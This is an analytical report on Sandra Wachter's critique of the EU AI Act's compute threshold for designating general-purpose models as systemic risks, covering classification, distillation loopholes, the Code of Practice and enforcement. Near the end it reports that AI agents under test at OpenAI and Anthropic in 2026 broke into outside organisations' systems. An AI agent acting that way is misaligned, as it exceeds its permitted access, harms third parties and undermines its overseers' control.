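# Sandra Wachter's critique of how the EU AI Act designates AI models as a systemic risk

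## What Wachter argued, and how the Act classifies general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or managing borders, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models. These are models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. Every provider of such a model (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The main criterion is the amount of computation used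 in training, and a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of computation.

In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2024), Sandra Wachter called that number "unworkable" as a proxy for danger or capability. Wachter is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. Her essay covers much more than general-purpose models. It starts with predictive AI, which helps decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, then turns to generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. A third part covers two directives on compensation for harm, the revised Product Liability Directive and the proposed AI Liability Directive.

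The essay closes with seven groups of recommendations. Wachter wants:

- independent assessors and auditors in place of self-assessment
- clearer responsibility along the chain from model developer to user
- test results that companies publish by default, with the burden on them to disprove bias
- a lower computation threshold, with other criteria beside it
- wider bans and a longer list of high-risk uses
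- a smaller carbon footprint
- liability rules under which victims have less to prove

Wachter argues that lobbying by large technology companies and member states watered the Act down. In her view, what remains relies too much on companies certifying themselves, gives authorities weak means of oversight and investigation, and contains wide exceptions for both the public and private sectors. She welcomes parts of it, such as the rights to complain and to receive an explanation, which Parliament secured during the negotiations. But she expects the Act to address a broad range of harms. In *The global implications of the limitations and loopholes* (2024), a summary for her institute, she argues that lawmakers focus on injury and property damage and neglect invisible harms such as bias, invasions of privacy and fabricated facts. Small models can cause all of these invisible harms.

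### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, contained no special provisions for generative AI. The Council's draft of November 2022 and the Parliament's draft of May 2023 added provisions covering both general-purpose models and the applications built on them. According to Wachter, Germany, France and Italy began a coordinated effort in November and December 2023 to remove most of the new provisions, and threatened to vote against the entire Act if the provisions weren't changed.

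Wachter holds that lobbying by two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, did much to motivate the three governments. Many people hoped these companies would grow into European rivals to OpenAI and Microsoft. The governments argued publicly that regulation could stifle the start-ups, deepen Europe's dependence on the United States and entrench the market power of American firms. Wachter concludes that this argument succeeded in weakening the rules. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Wachter thinks this made the episode worse, because Europe had accepted weaker rules partly to gain an independent alternative, which now looked less likely.

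Wachter cites Reuters for the three governments' joint position, the news site Euractiv for the start-ups' lobbying, and the Financial Times for the Microsoft deal. Her claim that the lobbying succeeded has thinner support. The article she cites for it dates from 4 December 2023, but Parliament and Council reached their informal agreement on 9 December, according to European Sources Online, a reference database on EU affairs, so the article cannot show what the lobbying achieved in that agreement. She also points to the final text's emphasis on transparency over liability, its preference for codes of conduct and its tiered approach. These may well be concessions, but she does not compare the successive drafts closely enough to establish that. The three governments evidently did not get everything she says they wanted, since binding duties for model providers survived.

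Wachter also dates the political agreement inconsistently, to October 2023 in her passage on general-purpose models and to December elsewhere in the essay. December is right for the Act as a whole, so the three governments were mostly trying to influence an unfinished text rather than reopen a finished one. She puts the Microsoft announcement "days after the final agreement", but it came about eleven weeks after the informal December deal and about two weeks before Parliament's formal vote on 13 March 2024.

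Under the Act, a company whose AI system falls in a high-risk field can judge for itself that the system poses no significant risk, and then sell it without waiting for approval. The EU usually prefers central approval, and Wachter suggests that lobbying might explain the departure, "but that remains speculative at this point". The remark concerns high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, but her abstract attributes self-certification and weak oversight to lobbying without any such reservation. Her history is best read as a well-sourced account of who pushed for what, and a plausible but unproven account of what they achieved. Her objections to the rules do not depend on this history.

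### What the threshold counts

The systemic-risk classification applies to models, not to the applications built on them. GPT-4 is a general-purpose AI model, while ChatGPT, which adds an interface and other components, is a general-purpose AI system. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating point operations and can generate language. The compute threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher.

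Computers usually store numbers that may have a fractional part, such as 0.037, as floating point numbers. A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on such numbers, such as a multiplication. Training a model takes vast numbers of these operations because the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal values to fit the training data. The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A processor that performed a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 317 years to perform that many, while ten thousand such processors running together at full speed would take less than twelve days.

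The threshold applies to the total number of computing operations, not the number per second. Wachter's essay uses FLOPS for this total, which can confuse readers because engineers often use the term for operations per second. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes the main training run and any other computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as generating artificial training data or fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run.

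In the same recital, the legislators explained why they used training computation. They reasoned that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, and that training computation was one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act took effect. They called the threshold an initial one and expected it to change with the technology.

### How a model enters the upper tier

The Act's systemic-risk classification starts from the definition in Article 3(65), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in a marked-up copy of the Act, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. The definition sets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health,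 safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other companies build on the model.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to these capabilities, which makes it hard to include a harm that models of every size produce in much the same way, however serious it is. Wachter instead takes her idea of systemic risk from Recital 110, whose examples include discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy as well as major accidents. Much of the disagreement about the threshold comes from whether one starts with the definition or the recital.

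The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as a systemic risk. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which are supposed to be established using technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act.

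The 10^25 figure belongs to the first route. A model trained with more computation than this is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so nobody has to run a benchmark first. Wachter writes that a model has systemic risks when its training computation exceeds the figure, unless the provider shows otherwise. That reasonably describes how most models will enter the tier, but it omits models below the figure whose measured capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The presumption doesn't cover these models, but they still qualify on the first route without a Commission decision.

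Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it learns that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters because companies reserve computing capacity long before a training run ends. *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning, so a provider can know in advance that its model will meet the condition. If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that the provider has not reported, it can designate the model itself.

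A provider can contest the result, but it bears the burden of proof. With its notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as a systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also require the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge. A small customer base would presumably not be enough.

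The Commission can designate models that the presumption misses. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, beginning with the technical ones: the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation or substitutes for it such as cost and energy use, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Later criteria go beyond the training run, and the Commission notes in its answers to questions about AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Other criteria concern reach, and Wachter points out that the annex gives a figure of 10,000 registered business users but no figure for end users.

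No single item in the annex is decisive, since the Commission is supposed to make an overall assessment. Article 51 allows designation for equivalent impact, which suggests that a widely used model of middling ability could qualify, but Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's power to designate a popular but not especially capable model is therefore less clear than the annex's reach criteria alone would suggest.

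Designation need not be permanent. A provider can ask the Commission for reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

### What each tier has to do

Classification matters because it determines which duties a provider has. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* contains most of the additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

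| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes, within two weeks of meeting the capability condition |
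| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | Yes |

Open-source providers are exempt only from the documentation duties in the first two rows of the table, and only if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Wachter describes this exception more broadly, writing that open-source providers are exempt from the ordinary duties unless their models carry systemic risk. An open-source developer whose model enters the upper tier loses the exemption and also takes on the new duties.

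Providers in both tiers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice until European technical standards are ready. A provider that follows neither the code nor the standards must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, did not change the definition of systemic risk or Articles 51 to 55.

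## Deciding which models count: the compute threshold tested

Wachter sets out her case against the compute threshold in little more than a page:

- Misinformation, bias and hallucination (fluent but false output) also occur in small models.
- Better training methods will let models below the line rival GPT-4.
- Image and video models may use huge amounts of computation without being more dangerous.
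- Providers gain by staying just under the line.
- Nobody had said how to treat a small model that a provider distils from a large one, meaning that the small model learns from the large one's outputs.

Wachter's efficiency argument has held up best. The Commission has since answered the distillation question, and its answer largely confirms her concern. Her objection about small models is a disagreement with the Act's definition of systemic risk, so no change to the compute threshold could settle it.

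### Harms that small models share

Wachter's example is Aleph Alpha, whose technology produced racist and sexist text in 2023 although the company had no model above the threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reports that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but that this pattern already appears far below the threshold of 10^25 operations.

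Few people would dispute those facts, but there is disagreement over whether such harms are "systemic". They hardly can be under the Act's definition, because small models cause them as well as large ones. Wachter is therefore rejecting the definition rather than exposing a gap in it. Recital 110 supports her broader reading, but she notes elsewhere in the essay that recitals are not legally binding.

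Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that other rules should deal with these harms. Rules on particular uses can address bias in hiring or education, and duties on every general-purpose model can address copyright and privacy. This answer is good for software that screens job applicants but weaker for an ordinary chatbot that invents facts, because that use mostly falls outside the high-risk rules and the provider of a small model has only the lower tier's light duties. Wachter has a strong case that the Act neglects such harms, but the remedy would be more duties for all general-purpose models, or a new definition.

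Others object to the concept of systemic risk itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, cites Carey's argument that the concept makes the law uncertain and leaves private companies to define the critical risks.

### Working out the count

The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token.

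DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. Researchers count only the parameters active for each token in such models, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
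| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |

Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained its largest model with 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives a rounder figure of 15 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Both totals are well above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

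The DeepSeek figures come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters in total, and using that number in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Counting only the active parameters puts the model below the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines also allow providers to estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours. With the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for a closely related chip, that comes to about 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This estimate is rough, since DeepSeek's chips can run faster at lower numerical precision, but it also puts the model below the threshold.

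### Which models are above the line

Wachter thought the threshold would probably cover only GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1. The models she listed as excluded were GPT-3.5, Claude, Llama 3, Luminous, Mistral Nemo, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Falcon.

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, support all three of her inclusions, with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. She was also right about Llama 3 and Falcon, but probably wrong about Claude. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which Anthropic released before her essay appeared.

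Wachter's sources did not support excluding Claude. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) had no compute estimate for Claude 3 in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, but thought it was likely among the largest models trained to date. Epoch AI's data page *Large-Scale AI Models*, which she also cites, warns that a list of models with known compute leaves out Claude 3. She may have mistaken a missing estimate for a low one.

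She also missed Mistral's larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, so Mistral, one of the companies that lobbied against the rules, may have trained models above the threshold.

These estimates are uncertain. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training computation from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known computation, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. An error of that size could mean that Claude 3 Opus is below the threshold. The method can also overstate the computation used to train efficient models. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, was 4.6 times the true figure.

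Epoch AI's latest list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher. Trade reports from spring 2026 give different totals, with 12 in one and more than 30 in another. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, so the lower total may be a count of developers.

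The systemic-risk tier will keep growing if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. That would make the tier less exclusive than Wachter feared, but because of growth in training compute rather than any improvement in how regulators identify dangerous models.

Epoch AI's list, which also bears on Wachter's point about image and video, contains no image models. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, so it falls below even the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model. The list includes three video models, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, but Epoch AI marks all three as speculative.

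So far, this objection concerns a handful of video models. Their providers can argue that the models lack high-impact capabilities, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that image and video models typically have a narrower range of abilities than language models. But the provider of a misclassified model would still have to meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument.

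### DeepSeek-V3 and the efficiency argument

Wachter predicted that much smaller models below the threshold could rival GPT-4 if trends continued. She cited a thin source for this, a 2023 news article about Anthropic's plans to compete with OpenAI. But in December 2024, four months after her essay, DeepSeek released V3, which is close to what she described.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, DeepSeek reported 88.5% for V3, 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, 88.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87.2% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. It also compared V3 and Llama before the training that turns them into chatbots, and reported 87.1% for V3 and 84.4% for Llama on MMLU, and 87.5% and 82.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

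V3 used about an eleventh of Llama's training computation and a similar fraction of its chip-hours. In practical coding tests by an outside developer, Aldo Cortesi, V3 tied for first with Claude Sonnet (InfoQ, 2025).

The Act's standard rises with the best models, so matching GPT-4, which was 21 months old when DeepSeek released V3, is not enough. V3 did match newer models, but DeepSeek's comparison left out OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. A tie on the MMLU benchmark therefore does not prove that V3 met the legal standard.

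If a model below the compute threshold had high-impact capabilities, the compute presumption would miss it, but its provider would still have the extra safety duties because the Act also classifies models by their measured capabilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, providers have to notify the Commission only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when they heavily modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a very efficient model could therefore be subject to every safety duty without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it would have to find out about them some other way.

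Hooker gives earlier examples of the same trend, such as Llama 3 8B easily outperforming Falcon 180B. The Llama model was trained on far more text, so the difference in training compute is smaller than the difference in parameters, but by the usual estimate it still used only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon.

Training after the main run makes the problem worse. Heim and Koessler cite research in which this later training improved models as much as 5 to 20 times the training computation would have, while fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could therefore perform like one at or above the threshold, even though its official count barely changed. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between computation and risk, but expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

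### Staying under the line, and distillation

Heim and Koessler doubt that providers can easily game the threshold. With a given design and training method, a provider that uses less computation to escape the rules will generally end up with a less capable model. Hooker is more worried and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target.

Leading developers have not limited their training compute to stay below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. A company whose next model would fall just above the threshold is probably more tempted to stay below it. Such a company also has some leeway, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith might have used slightly more than 10^25.

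Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several ways around a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one. The Commission's guidelines partly close these loopholes by requiring a provider that builds existing weights into a new model to count the computation used to produce them.

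The Commission is more lenient about distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. According to the annex to its guidelines, a provider need not count the computation used to train the large model, but must count the computation used to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes data the provider discards, so one that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100.

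For example, a company could have Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of private data and then train a new 70-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text would take about 8.1 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token, and training the new model would take 4.2 × 10^23. The total is about an eighth of the threshold, even though training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25.

DeepSeek distilled some of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning ability from another of its models, R1. Generating enough data to push V3 over the compute threshold would have required a model of V3's size to produce roughly 90 trillion tokens, six times as many as V3 was trained on in its main run.

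The rule is stricter, at least on paper, when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where the lifecycle ends. The company may therefore have the same duties for a small version of a model above the compute threshold as it has for the original. But if it trains the small model from scratch, it could argue that this is a new model with its own lifecycle, and the guidelines don't clearly settle whether that is right.

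That lifecycle rule doesn't apply when another company does the distilling. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and if the original was in the upper tier, the modified version is too. But a company that collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them hasn't obviously modified anything. The guidelines don't address this case directly, but the most natural reading is that the company has built a new model and must count the computation used to train it and to generate any private data. It may struggle to count the computation used to generate the data, because it often won't know how large the parent model is.

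The law firm Fenwick correctly points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a distilled model could still enter the upper tier based on its capabilities, but the Commission would again have to find the model without a notification. The guidelines also do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Computation after training

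Newer research examines a problem that Wachter's objections leave out. The Act counts only the computation used before a model's release, but many models now improve their answers by reasoning for longer or making several attempts, which takes more computation each time someone uses them. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably fall below the 10^25 threshold.

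Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that extra computation at this stage could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24. Ord also notes that many of these techniques stop helping after a while, though he shows one case where performance kept rising as computation increased 10,000-fold. Pistillo and Villalobos observe that cost is another limit, because the extra computation makes every answer more expensive.

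Researchers have not agreed on how to fix the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) favours including inference compute in any measure of performance. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a thousandfold excess in inference compute counts as roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. Ord expects serious problems with a combined threshold. One difficulty is that a provider can plan its training run, but customers help decide how much compute the model uses afterwards.

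### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold but call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. Computation correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk, but none of these links is perfect.

A provider can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold based on it spares most small firms. Capability tests require a trained model, and user numbers are available even later. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, and evaluations to determine what safeguards those models need.

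Hooker doubts that even this can work, because researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and lawmakers never justified choosing 10^25 over another number. Heim and Koessler reply that her essay oversimplifies what thresholds are for and misdescribes the existing rules. They have a point about the EU's threshold, since crossing it mainly obliges a provider to test its model and deal with the risks it finds.

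The Act's filter, however, is stricter than the one they describe. They want regulators to be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary, but the Act lets a provider above the threshold leave the systemic-risk tier only in exceptional cases, and the Commission won't accept the provider's safeguards as a reason. They also assume that models below the threshold are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, which is harder to believe after DeepSeek-V3.

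Wachter calls the compute threshold "unworkable", which is true of it as a measure of danger but not as a filter, because providers can calculate a model's training compute in advance and regulators can check it. Ansari wants far more control over models in use but still keeps training thresholds as a preliminary screen. The Commission would also need to regularly test the capabilities of models below the threshold, because their providers may have no duty to notify it.

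## Checking the designated models, and paying for harm

Wachter calls the upper tier's duties to test models and reduce their risks a step in the right direction, but thinks they change too little because the provider does the checking. The provider can use its own staff for the evaluations and adversarial testing (red teaming), and it doesn't have to publish the results or send them to a regulator. In her account, public authorities hear from the provider only after a serious incident has caused harm.

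That was somewhat overstated even in 2024. Providers must document their tests, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask for the documents, as Wachter mentions in a footnote. She doesn't discuss Article 92, which lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. But under the Act alone, the regulator doesn't receive test results automatically and has to decide to ask for them.

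### Self-assessment in the rest of the Act

Wachter sees the same weakness in the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. In the Commission's first draft, any system built for one of these uses had to meet the high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a provider can exempt its own system if the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
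- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement
- does preparatory work

Systems that profile people always remain high-risk. Wachter calls the exemptions "very vague and far reaching". In the version she analysed, the provider must register the system and show its assessment to authorities on request, but the public can't read the assessment. She doubts that the authorities will have the time or resources to check many assessments.

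Most providers whose systems stay in the high-risk category also certify themselves. The main exception is AI in products such as toys and medical devices, which an outside body has to assess. The other providers check their systems against technical standards and attach the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU law. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in working groups made up mostly of industry representatives, which civil society groups attend without a vote.

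Wachter contradicts herself on whether the EU could make outside assessment compulsory under the Act. She first writes that the binding text provides no way to do this, but later recommends that the Commission do it by delegated act, which can amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The recommendation is legally correct for most high-risk uses, because Article 43 gives the Commission this power. The power doesn't cover general-purpose models, so requiring outside assessment of every model in the upper tier would probably need new legislation.

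### Disclosure and standards

Wachter also objects that the Act relies on disclosure where it should set standards. She compares this to a village whose well contains high levels of lead, where the authorities tell households about the lead and leave them to install filters if they want to, instead of fixing the well. Similarly, a provider must document how well its model performs, but the Act sets no minimum performance, so the businesses and people who use the model have to decide what is good enough. Providers must also report energy consumption, but the Act does not limit it.

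Wachter wants binding minimum standards on bias, explainability and performance, for both providers and deployers (organisations that use AI in their own work). For bias, she would reverse the burden of proof, so that regulators presume a model is biased until its provider publishes tests showing otherwise.

The comparison with the well fits the lower tier better than the upper one, where providers must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. Lead is also much easier to regulate than bias, because chemists agree on how to measure it. Wachter cites her own finding that 13 of 20 popular bias tests fall short of European and British non-discrimination law. Developers can also satisfy some of the tests by making results worse for everyone, which in medicine could mean missing more cancers. If lawmakers choose a legal minimum hastily, they could make a bad test compulsory.

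She answers that somebody has to choose a test anyway, and that elected legislators have a better claim to do so than engineers. This is convincing for hiring software, where existing discrimination law defines much of what counts as unfair. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model with thousands of uses and no single acceptable error rate. Wachter also proposes setting many of these minimums through the technical standards, although she argues elsewhere in the essay that the bodies writing those standards lack the expertise and democratic legitimacy to make ethical choices.

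### What the Code of Practice added

Wachter draws on two rules for outside scrutiny in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms and search engines must give vetted researchers access to study systemic risks, and must undergo external audits of those risks and of whether the company's measures against them work. She would apply both rules to general-purpose models with systemic risk, provided that companies can't capture their auditors.

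The EU has moved partway towards this through a voluntary code. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* points out that the Act itself doesn't provide for external audits, and that outside testing came in with the code's first draft. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the work on the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs up to this chapter agrees to send the AI Office the following:

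| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| Model report, with the case for release, the relevant test results and any reports from outside evaluators | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| Updated report on each of its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
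| First report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

For companies that sign, this largely answers the complaint that authorities learn of trouble only afterwards. The model report must include random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can examine more than the scores. But the Office may not receive the report until the day of release, and the company doesn't have to wait for approval.

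Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators before release. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It must justify using either exemption in its model report.

After release, outside evaluators get free access to the model, including its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This resembles the researcher access Wachter wanted. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes, while under the DSA a national regulator vets the researchers. The code also has no full counterpart to the DSA's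 compulsory audits of whether a company's safety measures work.

The code also does not set the minimum standards Wachter asked for. Signatories promise to release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company defines what is acceptable and justifies its definition to the AI Office.

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
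- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

This list leaves out bias and covers misinformation only in part, since manipulation would include a large persuasion campaign but not a chatbot that gets its facts wrong. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have to assess discrimination only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk of their model. This largely leaves the harms that concern Wachter most to the companies' judgement.

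The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign could argue that its internal tests satisfy the Act, and Recital 114 supports that argument because it mentions both internal and independent external testing.

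### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Stan (2026) reported these powers just before they took effect, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

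The unit that evaluates models reportedly has 36 staff. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the compute threshold by mid-2025, which leaves about one person per model, not counting the work of finding capable models below the threshold. Wachter raised the concern that authorities lack the resources to test companies' claims about high-risk systems, but it applies here too.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of one incident from a company blog. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did tell the AI Office, as well as the public, about its July incident. They think the Act required OpenAI to report it, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

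A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported a different incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which published the confirmation, notes that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The code is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

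In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

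It isn't clear that the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. The exemption is for testing before a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on whether the models were already on sale. The code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law. If the exemption applies, the EU will have little power over dangerous tests of unreleased models, a gap Wachter doesn't mention in her essay.

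### Who pays for harm

No system of checks will prevent every harm, so victims need a way to claim compensation. When Wachter wrote, the EU was working on two directives for this purpose. One updated the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, so that it explicitly covered software, including AI. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault.

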